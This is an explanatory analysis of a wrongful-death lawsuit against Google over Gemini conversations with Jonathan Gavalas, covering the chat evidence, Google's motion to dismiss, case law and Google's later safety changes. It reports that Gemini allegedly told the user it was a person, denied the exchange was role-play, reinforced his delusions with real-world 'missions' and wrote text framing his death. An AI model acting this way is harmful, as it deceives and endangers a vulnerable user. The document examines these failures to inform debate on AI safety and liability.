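A Google spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, a description that doesn't appear in the 4 March statement. Wallman, in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, reports the same description beside the complaint's opening, where the lawyers describe Gavalas as "trapped in a collapsing reality". The two accounts differ on what he believed, because a person in a role-play normally knows that the story is invented.

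Some of the log supports Google. Gemini's replies described the exchange as fictitious role-play several times, and Gavalas did things that someone directing a piece of fiction might do. He named the character, told Gemini that he had taught it "how to live and love", and repeatedly returned the conversation to the story.

But a man who believed the fiction might do the same, pleading with his wife to take it back if she suddenly denied loving him. His prompts show that he wanted the character to return, but not whether he knew she was a character.

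His question in August is better evidence. According to the Miami Herald, the lawsuit quotes Gemini's answer as "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." People who know they are writing a story with a chatbot have little reason to ask, so the question suggests that he was unsure. He could have been asking as part of the plot, and the surrounding messages would help to show this. Even so, it would have been safer to answer outside the plot, because mistaking a sincere question for part of the story is much worse than briefly interrupting the story.

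Gemini may have given that answer because it was playing a character who believes she is conscious, and such a character would naturally deny being in a role-play. So Google's description could correctly explain Gemini's replies and still misdescribe Gavalas's state of mind. Role-play is usually harmless because the player can stop and get a straight answer about what is real, but when Gavalas asked for one, Gemini's reply continued the story.

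Less than two weeks before his death, Gavalas told the chatbot that it was a person and not an AI. According to Daily Citizen, it replied, "You're right. I'm not AI. I'm a person." Google's claim that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" is therefore true of only some replies. Google's statement leaves out the denials, and a user who received both reminders and denials could choose which to believe.

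Evidence from outside the chats also suggests he had stopped treating the story as a game. Gavalas once told his father that Gemini had convinced him AI can be real, and in late September he abruptly quit the family business where he ran daily operations, according to To Vima. He also told Gemini he went to the storage site with knives. The log proves only that he wrote this, but location data from his phone could confirm the trip. If he went, it is very hard to believe he thought he was only playing.

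Edelson told Chow that companies' response to such cases is "going to be a 'blame the victim' thing." Chow's article mentions OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. Google's spokesperson did not accuse Gavalas of breaking a rule, but calling the chats role-play shifts some responsibility towards him, since it implies that he helped to write the story. Daily Citizen reports that Google argued its interventions should shield it from liability. That argument does not appear in the 4 March statement, which came two months before Google's motion to dismiss.

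### What one log can establish

Joel Gavalas found the log on his son's computer, and what the public knows of it comes from his lawyers and the Journal. The newspaper learned of the case from a tip to its columnist Julie Jargon, who had been covering an earlier killing linked to ChatGPT, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. The family has an interest in how the log appears, but outright forgery is unlikely because Google probably has its own records of the conversations and could expose it. On the day of the lawsuit, Google made specific claims about the chats, which suggests that it had already consulted some record of them.

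Selective use of the chat log is a more realistic problem. Even if the 42-page complaint consisted entirely of quotations, and its pages held as much text as those of the printed log, it would reproduce only about 2 per cent of the conversations. The lawyers naturally chose the worst passages, while Google chose the reminders and referrals.

Excerpts can still settle some disputes. One genuine message in which Gemini encouraged Gavalas to die is enough to show that it broke Google's rules, however many good replies surrounded it. Likewise, one genuine hotline referral is enough to disprove the complaint's allegation, read literally, that there were "no safeguards at all". Excerpts are much less useful for judging whether Gemini "usually" reinforced the delusion, or referred him to help whenever he needed it, because that also depends on the messages that weren't quoted.

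A short excerpt can also change the sense of a message. O'Brien presents a phrase about Gavalas joining his "AI wife in a pocket universe" as part of a suicide note that Gemini drafted. In the longer passage in To Vima, Gemini's reply describes his family having to give that explanation and calls it "a cruelty", then suggests that he leave notes describing a new purpose. The longer passage isn't reassuring, since it treats his family's grief as a problem of wording, but it differs from a plain draft of a suicide note. A court would need the full exchange to judge what Gemini was doing.

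Even the full text of a voice conversation wouldn't record how warm or urgent the voice sounded, which matters for a product that responds to emotion. It may not record an on-screen crisis panel either. If the Journal counted only hotline numbers in Gemini's replies, Google may have shown Gavalas more than seven referrals. If the count includes panels, some may have appeared while he was talking and not looking at the screen.

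The chat log can show that Gavalas was frightened and said so, and what Gemini replied, but not whether he would have lived if Gemini had ended the story in September. He was also going through a divorce, faced a criminal charge and had just left his job. Experts could use the log to trace how his beliefs changed after particular replies, but to judge what caused his death they would also need his medical history and testimony from people who knew him.

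## Google's motion to dismiss and the arguments against it

Google filed a motion to dismiss the lawsuit in May 2026. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim, so the motion doesn't depend on whose account of the chat log is right. Google argues that they wouldn't, because the alleged harm came from words and product liability law doesn't cover words. Joel Gavalas's lawyers reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect a dangerously designed product, and that Gemini's output isn't speech. No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

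For now, the court must assume that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times and that nobody intervened. Google's best evidence is the reminders and hotline referrals in the log, which will probably count for little until later in the case. That could change if the judge treats the whole log as part of the complaint because the complaint quotes it heavily.

### The filings so far

Mealey's dates the motion to 15 May, but Google must have filed it by 13 May, when MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarised it and attached a copy. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) covered the family's opposition on 17 June. Google had filed its reply by the evening of 15 July, California time. The court's default timetable allows two weeks for an opposition and another week for a reply, so the lawyers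 probably agreed on a slower schedule. The reply is the latest reported filing, and there is no public report of a hearing or an amended complaint.

In April, AI Law Wiki listed Virginia K. DeMarchi as the judge and 2 June as the date of the first case management conference. DeMarchi is a magistrate judge and can decide a motion to dismiss only if both sides consent. A district judge may therefore have taken over the case since then.

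If DeMarchi still has the case, *Bogard v. TikTok* may help Google. In February 2025, she dismissed all the claims in that case against Google and TikTok but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. The companies then renewed their objections, which included the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for content supplied by others. The *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* dismissed the new version too. But *Bogard* concerned videos posted by users, whereas Google's own model generated the messages to Gavalas.

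### Whether the claims are about design or output

Google first argues that the claims are really based on Gemini's output, even though the complaint contains allegations about Gemini's design. Most of the motion depends on this argument.

The most helpful ruling for the family is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought over her son's use of Character.AI. Google was also a defendant. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including wrongful death. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

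*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes Conway's reasoning on products. Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. But she found that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects. She therefore treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from those defects and not from ideas expressed in the app. She cited a Florida case in which the court treated the Lyft app as a product after a man hit by a Lyft driver sued over a defect in it.

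So Conway agreed with Google that expression isn't a product. Her ruling helps the Gavalas family only if their claims really are about design.

A federal judge in the Northern District of California, where the Gavalas case is pending, took the opposite approach in a suit against Netflix. A girl had killed herself after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. Her family's lawyers tried to avoid the precedents on books and films by suing over Netflix's recommendation algorithm and its failure to warn. The judge dismissed the case, writing that "Without the content, there would be no claim" (Tone, 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*). Tone works for FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group that filed a brief in the Netflix appeal, and firmly sides with the defendants in this debate.

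The Gavalas complaint passes Conway's test but fails the Netflix one. Without voice, memory and a model that stayed in role, there might have been no two-month relationship with "Xia". Without the messages about missions and death, the same features would have given Gavalas an ordinary assistant. If the harm required both the design and the messages, showing that one was necessary doesn't settle which of them the claim is about. Each test also goes too far if applied strictly. Conway's would turn any claim over a chatbot's words into a design claim, because the design makes all of its output possible. The Netflix test would treat a claim over a medicine bottle labeled with the wrong dose as a claim about words, because there would be no claim without the label's text.

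It seems more useful to ask whether Google could have prevented the harm without anyone judging the ideas in the messages. If so, the claim looks like one about design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned similarly in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash had sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The court let the claim proceed because Snap could have made the feature safer without policing what its users posted. The ruling left the First Amendment and the meaning of "product" undecided, but federal judges in California have to follow it on Section 230.

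### Memory, an automatic stop and a single sentence

In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who had dismissed the Netflix suit, considered the features of social media apps one at a time rather than deciding whether the apps as a whole were products. Three parts of the Gavalas case would have quite different outcomes under that approach.

Persistent memory is the easiest feature to treat as design, because it works the same way whatever the subject. Google could have left it off by default, or made memories expire after a week, without deciding which ideas a user may read. Google can reply, correctly, that memory did harm only because of what it brought back, but neither change would target particular words.

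The family would find it harder to show that Gemini's memory feature made a difference. Google introduced it the day after Gavalas called the voice "way too real", so his attachment had begun without it. He could also have retold the story at the start of each chat, though doing so daily might have reminded him that he was writing it himself.

The argument over a missing automatic stop depends heavily on what would trigger it. A three-hour limit on every Gemini Live session would work without anyone reading the conversation, so it would apply equally to a chat with Xia and a question about tax. But the allegation about the 38 flags points to a stop triggered by messages about self-harm or violence. Google can answer that with the argument in its reply brief that nobody can sue over "editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond", in the words of MLex's *Google files reply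 in support of dismissing US case over Florida man's* (2026).

That argument is strong when the judgement is about a subject, such as whether Gemini will discuss the history of euthanasia, but weaker when Gemini stops because of the user's condition. A theatre that halts a play because someone in the audience has collapsed isn't making an editorial judgement about the play. The distinction is less clear in practice, because software can detect a user's distress only from what he writes, and it may mistake a novelist's fiction for distress.

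A particular sentence from Gemini, such as one presenting death as the way for Gavalas to join the chatbot, is the hardest part to treat as a design defect, because a court would have to judge the words themselves. The family's lawyers would do better to use the sentence as evidence of a defect elsewhere in the design, much as a crash can be evidence of faulty brakes. They could argue that training Gemini to stay in role made such sentences likely and that Google had no working check to catch them. Google would presumably answer that choosing which replies to reward in training is also a choice about words.

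Gemini's reply that the conversation was not a role-play may be an exception. It is a factual statement about the product, so it is more like a false label than an idea in a book. Companies have much less freedom to misdescribe what they sell than to publish opinions. Google could still argue that the reply was part of the fiction.

### Winter and the limits of product liability

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision, is an obstacle to a claim about words alone. The published summaries of Google's motion don't name the case, but the motion probably cites it. MLex reports that the motion contrasts "tangible products" with "intangible ideas", which closely follows *Winter*.

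Two people foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate mushrooms that the book had led them to think were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming that the book was a defective product and that the publisher had been negligent in not checking it. They lost on both claims. The court wrote that product liability law "is geared to the tangible world", and compared the book to a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, in which the paper and print may be a product but the ideas are not.

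The court based its reasoning on the purpose of strict product liability. A manufacturer pays for a defect even if it was careful, because a buyer can't inspect every part of a complicated machine and the manufacturer is better placed to prevent and insure against failures. Tone argues that neither reason applies to words, since readers can weigh an idea and reject it, and authors can't foresee everything people will do with it. The court also feared that the threat of liability would discourage people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury, including how to cut trees and keep bees.

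Other courts have reasoned similarly about games. Sheila Watters sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide, saying he had become so absorbed in the game that he could no longer separate its fantasies from reality. The Gavalas complaint makes much the same claim about Gemini. The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against Watters, partly because the only practical way to keep the game from a "mentally fragile" person would be not to sell it. In Connecticut, a judge rejected a product claim by a mother who alleged that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son.

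*Winter* matters most of these decisions because a federal trial judge in California has to follow it, unless later decisions by California courts show that state law is different. The Dungeons & Dragons and Mortal Kombat rulings come from other parts of the country, so the judge can consider them but doesn't have to follow them.

But the family can also draw an argument from *Winter*. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the book to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Gemini resembles the compass in some uses and the book in others. Gavalas used it as an instrument when he sent it the photograph of a licence plate, and it gave him a false answer, but it was producing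 fiction when it wrote to him as his wife.

The publisher in *Winter* also hadn't written the book and couldn't watch readers picking mushrooms, whereas Google built the system that composed each message for one man in reply to what he had just written. The Sixth Circuit's worry about fragile customers carries less weight here. A board game is the same for everyone who buys it, but Gemini already refused romantic role-play on teenagers' accounts, so Google could change its behaviour for some users without withdrawing it from sale. These differences are good reasons to expect more care from Google than from a publisher. It is less clear that they make Gemini's words a product, and a judge could find them persuasive but still think they belong in a negligence claim.

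Congress could settle the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to Rinkerman, the bill says it does this "without implicating expressive speech", but courts would still decide whether that is true.

### Whether Gemini's output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits what a court can do even in a lawsuit between a father and a company, because the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court uses state power to punish speech when it awards damages for it.

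Google says that courts have rejected similar product claims to avoid the "difficult" First Amendment questions that would otherwise arise. If the judge reads product liability law narrowly, Google wins on those claims without the court having to decide the First Amendment question.

The family's lawyers have taken a bolder position. According to MLex, they argue that "Gemini’s outputs are not speech at all", and that Google's deliberate design choices don't turn computer-generated text into protected expression. Presumably they want to show that there is no constitutional question to avoid, because no speech is involved.

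Conway came close to this view in *Garcia*, but how close is disputed. The Tech Justice Law Project, which was on Megan Garcia's side, summarises the ruling as holding that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention. That overstates the ruling, since Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech (quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's note *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), she declined to decide in the defendants' favour at that stage because they hadn't explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. Lyons, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute who thinks that many outputs do deserve protection, more accurately writes that the court "punted" (*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026).

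Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett doubted that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions in the same way when an algorithm makes them without human involvement. She was writing only for herself, so no court has to follow her opinion. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Conway was also a Florida judge applying Florida tort law, so the California court does not have to follow her ruling.

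The riskiest claim in the family's opposition is probably that chatbot output is "not speech at all". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns in a joint brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology in *Garcia* that the government could ban chatbots that criticise it if their output had no First Amendment protection. A judge can avoid that result and still rule for the family, for instance by holding that a limit on session length has little to do with speech.

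EFF also says that chatbot output can reflect the choices of the people who build and use the software, and that users have a right to receive information. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes the same point about users' rights in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Google took up this point in its reply, arguing that the First Amendment protects more than speakers and prevents "forced censorship" of expressive tools such as Gemini.

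This seems to be Google's best constitutional argument, because it doesn't require a machine to have intentions. Gavalas was one of hundreds of millions of listeners, and a rule that protected him might limit what Gemini could tell the others. Tone argues that a developer can't review every output in advance as a newspaper reviews its articles, so the threat of liability would lead it to block whole subjects. Gemini might then stop helping the lighthouse writer with sad endings. But how much other users lose depends on the rule. If a company were liable only for continuing a story after its own software had repeatedly flagged the user, it would have little reason to stop answering questions about mushrooms.

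Google's argument about editorial judgement is less convincing for the worst messages. Google said publicly on 4 March that it had designed Gemini not to suggest self-harm, and its guidelines forbade encouraging suicide. It is hard to see how a message that broke those rules could express Google's editorial choices. The argument works better for romantic role-play with adults, which Google's published rules did not prohibit.

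Even if Gemini's output is speech, the family could still win. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's First Amendment defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, in calls and text messages, to kill himself. The Minnesota Supreme Court gave speech more protection in 2014, striking down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but allowing the ban on assisting it. Tone also accepts that courts distinguish general information from informed collaboration in a particular crime. They have allowed suits over a magazine's "gun for hire" advertisement and a detailed manual for hit men. But the defendants in the Carter and Minnesota cases were people who knew what they were encouraging, and nobody has shown that anyone at Google knew about Gavalas's conversations.

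### Negligence and the warnings

A ruling that Gemini's output isn't a product wouldn't end the whole case. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that duty can exist without a product. Google therefore argues more broadly in its reply that a "hazard" found in words and ideas can't support any tort claim.

Two older California cases reached different results on liability for deaths linked to speech. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a state appeals court held that Ozzy Osbourne and his record company owed no duty to a young man who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's music, including the song "Suicide Solution". But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a contest in which listeners raced to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chasing the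 disc jockey had forced another driver off the road, killing the driver. The court found no First Amendment obstacle to liability. The *McCollum* court distinguished *Weirum* because the radio station had been urging its listeners, in real time, to do something dangerous.

On the facts alleged, Gemini's "missions" resemble the radio contest in *Weirum* more than the song, because Gemini gave Gavalas real addresses and tasks and changed its replies as he reported back. *Weirum* is also a decision of California's highest court, and a federal judge must follow that court's interpretation of the state's negligence law. It may be the family's best precedent, although the person killed in that case was a bystander, not a listener.

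That difference matters because California courts require "a very high degree of foreseeability" when the harm is suicide, as the Netflix judge put it. Tone argues that a company with so many users can't follow each conversation closely enough to foresee what one person will do. He concedes that repeated warnings would strengthen a claim that the harm was foreseeable, but thinks they wouldn't be enough to create a duty. He is referring to warnings about a model's general behaviour, whereas the 38 flags, if the allegation is accurate, were about one identified customer.

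Tone also compares a chatbot's output to advice from a stranger. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The court held that the man owed the visitor no duty, because the law presumes that an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can judge what he hears. The comparison fits this case poorly because the complaint alleges that Gavalas had lost touch with reality, and because a stranger would not have had a record of seven weeks of his conversations.

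The failure-to-warn claim has a causation problem that the one in *Garcia* didn't. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her 14-year-old son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted that this was enough to connect the missing warning to his death. Gavalas was 36, and his father couldn't have taken Gemini away from him. The family would have to argue that Gavalas would have heeded a clear warning, perhaps at the start, before he was attached to Xia. It is harder to believe he would have heeded one in the later weeks, given the exchanges in which he argued Gemini out of its reminders.

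Google will probably argue that it warned Gavalas. It made a similar argument in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made up about him, including accusations of rape and a criminal record. Google argued that no reasonable reader would rely on the output, given its disclaimers about accuracy. Adams, a Delaware state judge, refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026. Adams wouldn't consider the disclaimers yet because nothing before the court showed their wording or who had seen them. The judge contrasted the suit with a Georgia case that OpenAI had won partly because of its disclaimers, but only after the parties had exchanged evidence. The reminders and hotline referrals in Gavalas's log may well have little effect on the motion but a good deal more at trial.

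*Starbuck* is also relevant to proving what Google knew. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the statements he is suing over. Adams accepted that these letters could support a finding that the people responsible knew of the problem and did nothing, but Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google knew. An automated flag that nobody read wouldn't prove this, which could matter for the punitive damages Joel Gavalas is seeking.

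The ruling is otherwise of limited use to the family. It isn't binding in California, and it doesn't deal with product liability or Section 230. Google assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claim was viable. Delaware's pleading standard is also lower than the federal one. A claim there survives if success is possible, while a federal claim must be plausible, which Adams describes as between possible and probable. Under the Delaware standard, Adams even credited a chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, which a federal judge might well not do.

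### Section 230 and the business-practices claims

The brief summaries of the motion from MLex and Mealey's don't mention Section 230, causation or Gemini's terms of service. If Google left out Section 230, that would fit its recent practice. Google used that defence in *Bogard*, where users had supplied the videos, but Section 230 wasn't among the three arguments Adams considered in *Starbuck*, where Google's AI had written the text.

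Google probably hasn't raised Section 230 as a defence because of the law's wording. Under Section 230, an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else, but the law doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Rinkerman reports that the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI* already uses this wording to argue that a company whose model composes its own replies can't claim the protection. Google could say that Gemini builds its replies from users' prompts and from training text that other people wrote, but that would be awkward to combine with the claim that Gemini's refusals reflect Google's own editorial judgement. Google could still raise the defence later if the case survives.

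The claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) look more vulnerable than the rest. Mealey's reports that Google says Joel Gavalas hasn't alleged any basis for them. It doesn't give Google's reasons, but several are possible. A person suing under the UCL must have lost money or property, and can only recover that loss or get a court order, not damages for a death. Jonathan Gavalas paid $250 a month for his subscription, which probably meets the first condition. But the Ninth Circuit held in 2020 that a plaintiff in federal court can't get money back under the UCL unless ordinary damages would be inadequate, and the family is asking for ordinary damages. Because Jonathan is dead, it may also be hard to get a court order to change Gemini, which usually requires a threat of future harm to the plaintiff.

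The UCL also lets plaintiffs sue over a breach of another law. California's companion chatbot law would be an obvious choice, and the plaintiff in *Emma v. Google* relies on it directly, according to the EdTech Law Center. But the law took effect only in 2026, after Gavalas's death.

A split decision seems more likely than a complete win for either side. The judge could dismiss the UCL claims and any product claim based on particular messages, but keep the negligence claim and the parts of the design claim that concern memory or the lack of a stop. Judges often let plaintiffs rewrite a complaint after a first dismissal, as Judge DeMarchi did in *Bogard*. The family could then describe the design features in more detail and rely less on quotes from the chats.

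If any claim survives, Google has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The case would move to discovery, where the family could request records of what Google's systems did after each of the 38 flags. If the judge permanently dismisses every claim, the family could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which would probably have to decide how far a ruling about a mushroom book applies to a chatbot.

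## What Google changed in Gemini after the suit was filed

On 7 April 2026, 34 days after Joel Gavalas sued, Google announced a new hotline panel for Gemini users who may be suicidal. It also said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, and it pledged $30 million to crisis hotlines. The panel makes it easier to reach a person who can help. But Google announced no limit on Gemini playing an adult user's wife, and it did not fully adopt any of the four design changes the family wants the court to order. The lawsuit probably influenced the timing, though Google was also under pressure from a new California law, a federal inquiry and other lawsuits.

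### The announcement of 7 April

*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), by Google's clinical director for mental health and a vice-president for trust and safety, described two on-screen panels for different levels of risk. The milder panel, "Help is available", appears when a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health. Google called it redesigned, so Gemini already had an earlier version. The crisis panel appears when the software detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, and lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline, or open its website. A man who writes that he has slept badly since his divorce might get the milder panel, but he should get the crisis panel if he writes that he doesn't want to wake up tomorrow.

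With the crisis panel, people don't have to copy down a number and switch to another app, which helps if they are willing to ask for help for only a few minutes. But the panel still appears only if Gemini detects a crisis, and the lighthouse writer's message might bring up either panel or neither.

Google promised that once the crisis panel "is activated", the option to get help would stay "clearly available" for the rest of the conversation. It isn't clear what activates the panel. Tolomia (2026), in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, writes that it stays on screen after the user engages with it. If so, it might not stay for someone who ignores it, who arguably needs it more. Engadget reports in *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* that users can also dismiss the panel. A smaller link may remain after they close it, but Google didn't say.

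The promise also covers only one conversation. Gemini's memory can continue a story in a new chat, but Google did not promise that the panel would appear there. A user in Gavalas's position might therefore open a new chat and keep talking to the chatbot wife without seeing the panel. Google also did not explain how the panel works in Gemini Live.

Google also wrote that it designs Gemini's replies to encourage people to seek help and to avoid validating urges to self-harm. This goes further than the 2025 app guidelines, which listed what Gemini should avoid but not how it should respond to a suicidal user. However, Google only described this approach in a blog post and didn't commit Gemini to any particular steps, such as leaving a role-play before offering the hotline.

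Of these changes, the training on false beliefs is the most directly relevant to what happened to Gavalas. Google said it had trained Gemini "not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs" and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". When Gavalas sent his photograph of a licence plate, a reply consistent with this training would have acknowledged that he felt watched, then told him that Gemini couldn't trace the plate and that the photograph didn't show anyone following him.

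Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Mental Health Tools to Gemini Chatbot After Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Google gave no further details of this training. Google didn't say which versions of Gemini had received it or when. Google's phrase "We have trained" could describe work it finished before the lawsuit.

The training also has to deal with fiction. If a user asks Gemini to play a detective's partner, Gemini may agree that a black car is following them as part of the story. A Google spokesperson described Gavalas's conversations as role-play. If the software also classified them as role-play, it might not identify any false belief to correct. The new training would help most if Gemini also checked, from time to time, whether the user still knew the story was invented.

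Google.org, the company's charitable arm, is giving the $30 million to hotlines around the world over three years. The money doesn't change how Gemini behaves, but funding hotlines makes sense alongside the new panel, because a button that connects people to a hotline is of little use if they then face a long wait.

Google also announced $4 million for work with ReflexAI, whose software trains people for crisis conversations, but did not make clear whether this is part of the $30 million. Google staff will provide free help developing Prepare, a ReflexAI tool that lets volunteers practise mental health crisis conversations with a partner they know is software. ReflexAI will also build Gemini into its training products.

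Google made the larger pledge, of $30 million, five weeks after its 4 March statement on the lawsuit, though some accounts get the date wrong. AI Law Wiki lists the pledge as part of Google's response to the lawsuit, alongside the condolences and the claim about hotline referrals from that statement. In the statement, Google promised to "continue to improve our safeguards and invest in this vital work" but did not pledge any money.

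### Protections Google already had for minors

The announcement also described "persona protections" for minors, which are meant to stop Gemini from acting like a companion or claiming to be human or to have human attributes. Related protections are meant to prevent emotional dependence by keeping Gemini from using language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs". A third set is meant to stop Gemini from encouraging bullying.

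Health Tech World reported that Google had "added" these protections, but Google called them "existing". Common Sense Media's tests support Google on the main point, since the teenage version of Gemini was already refusing romantic role-play in September 2025. Google may have changed details of the protections since then.

The protections wouldn't have applied to Gavalas, who was 36, but they cover much of what his father's lawyers object to. The complaint and the published transcripts include replies that present Gemini as a person, declare love for Gavalas and express a need for him. Google had therefore identified these behaviours as risky for minors and developed ways to restrict them, but in April it did not extend the restrictions to adults.

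Google could have extended some of them without banning romantic role-play. Many adults would object if Gemini refused to write love scenes with them, but far fewer would object if it always answered truthfully when sincerely asked whether it was a person. It is hard to tell when the question is sincere, but Google could let users signal that themselves, for example with a button that pauses the story.

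### The changes the suit demands

The family hopes the lawsuit will make Google "fix a product that will otherwise continue pushing vulnerable users toward violence", as quoted by CBS News. International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* lists four changes that the family, in its complaint, asks the court to order.

| Change the suit demands | What Google announced on 7 April | Status |
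|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown when Google's systems flag self-harm content | A hotline panel that stays available as the conversation continues | Not mentioned |
| No romantic "soulmate" framing | Existing limits on simulated intimacy, for minors only | Partly met |
| No invented stories tied to real places and targets | General training not to reinforce false beliefs | Not mentioned |
| Human review of crises | Buttons for the user to contact a hotline, with no review by Google | Not mentioned |

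Calling the second demand "partly met" is generous, because the limits for minors predate the lawsuit. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that the family's lawyers also want warnings about psychosis and delusion. Google wrote in April that Gemini is no substitute for therapy or crisis support, but it didn't warn that long conversations might harm someone.

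Google disagrees with the demand for a shutdown. In STAT's *Google clinical director says AI can be a ‘bridge’*, Jones Bell argued that making the product safer and strengthening its "bridge" to support would help more people than shutting it down, though she said a shutdown can seem like a way to prevent harm. HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026) quotes Google's view that simply ending these conversations "could do more harm than good".

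This argument is serious because a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may feel rejected if the chat ends, and may not admit to them again. Ending the chat would also cut off anyone the software flagged by mistake.

But the argument assumes that the conversation does the user at least some good, and in Gavalas's case the conversation was the alleged source of the danger. The complaint says the 38 flags came within five weeks. If those weeks ended with his death, the first flag came around 28 August. Ending the conversation then would have interrupted it about a month before he drove to the airport with knives. He could have got around the shutdown, but he would have had to rebuild the story.

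Google also reported in its motion to dismiss that Gemini had once tried to end the conversation for safety reasons. Google wrote that Gavalas told the chatbot it had misinterpreted him, according to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch. The episode helps Google show that Gemini responded to danger, but it also shows the weakness of leaving the decision to the model, because a user can dispute the model's reply, which an automatic shutdown would prevent.

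Google could end the role-play without ending the conversation. After a message about suicide, the software could remove the character's name and history from the model's input and keep them out for a week. Gemini would keep talking to the user as plain software, with the hotline panel on screen. This would address Jones Bell's concern about abandoning people in distress and much of the family's complaint. Some users would grieve for the lost character, so the first reply after the change would need careful wording.

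The demand about missions responds to Gemini's use of real places, one of the stranger features of the case. Gemini allegedly offered to find Gavalas an arms broker in South Florida, according to the Miami Herald. Google could write a rule against telling a user to go to a real address and harm someone there. Banning all fiction set in real places would go too far, since it would rule out most crime novels. Google's guidelines already forbade calls to violence, so the family is in effect asking for a reliable check that enforces them.

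Google's announcement covered suicide, self-harm and false beliefs but didn't specifically address users who might hurt other people. That is a large omission given the alleged missions, because a suicide hotline isn't set up to protect strangers at an airport. Fortune (2026) describes the case as the first against an AI company to raise the question of its responsibility when users tell a chatbot about plans for mass violence.

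Google's new panel connects people to trained staff, but only if they want to talk. A man who believes that federal agents are monitoring him may be especially unwilling to call a number that appears on his screen. Human review could protect users who won't seek help, because it doesn't require them to press a button.

In KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Jennifer King, a data policy fellow at Stanford, called the new guardrails obviously necessary but thought companies could have anticipated some of the harm. She partly blamed chatbots' agreeableness, and said that people who study these problems are often "not part of the process". That last criticism applies less to Google than to the industry in general, because a clinical director co-wrote the announcement and clinical experts helped develop the milder panel. But Google didn't name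 those experts or publish their advice.

Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, wanted proof that companies use clinically validated guidelines, and asked who makes the decision when a crisis appears, and how. In Gemini, software makes the first decision. Google has not published its detection threshold or how many suicidal users fall below it. Without those figures, an outside clinician can judge the panel's design but not whether the right people see it.

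### Changes between May and December

The later changes that Google made public were small. Its help pages from July and August 2026 describe how it enforces its rules on misuse and what its filters for minors cover, but they add no equivalent protections for adults. As of early December, there was no public report that Google had introduced an automatic shutdown, a limit on romantic role-play for adults or human review meant to protect suicidal users.

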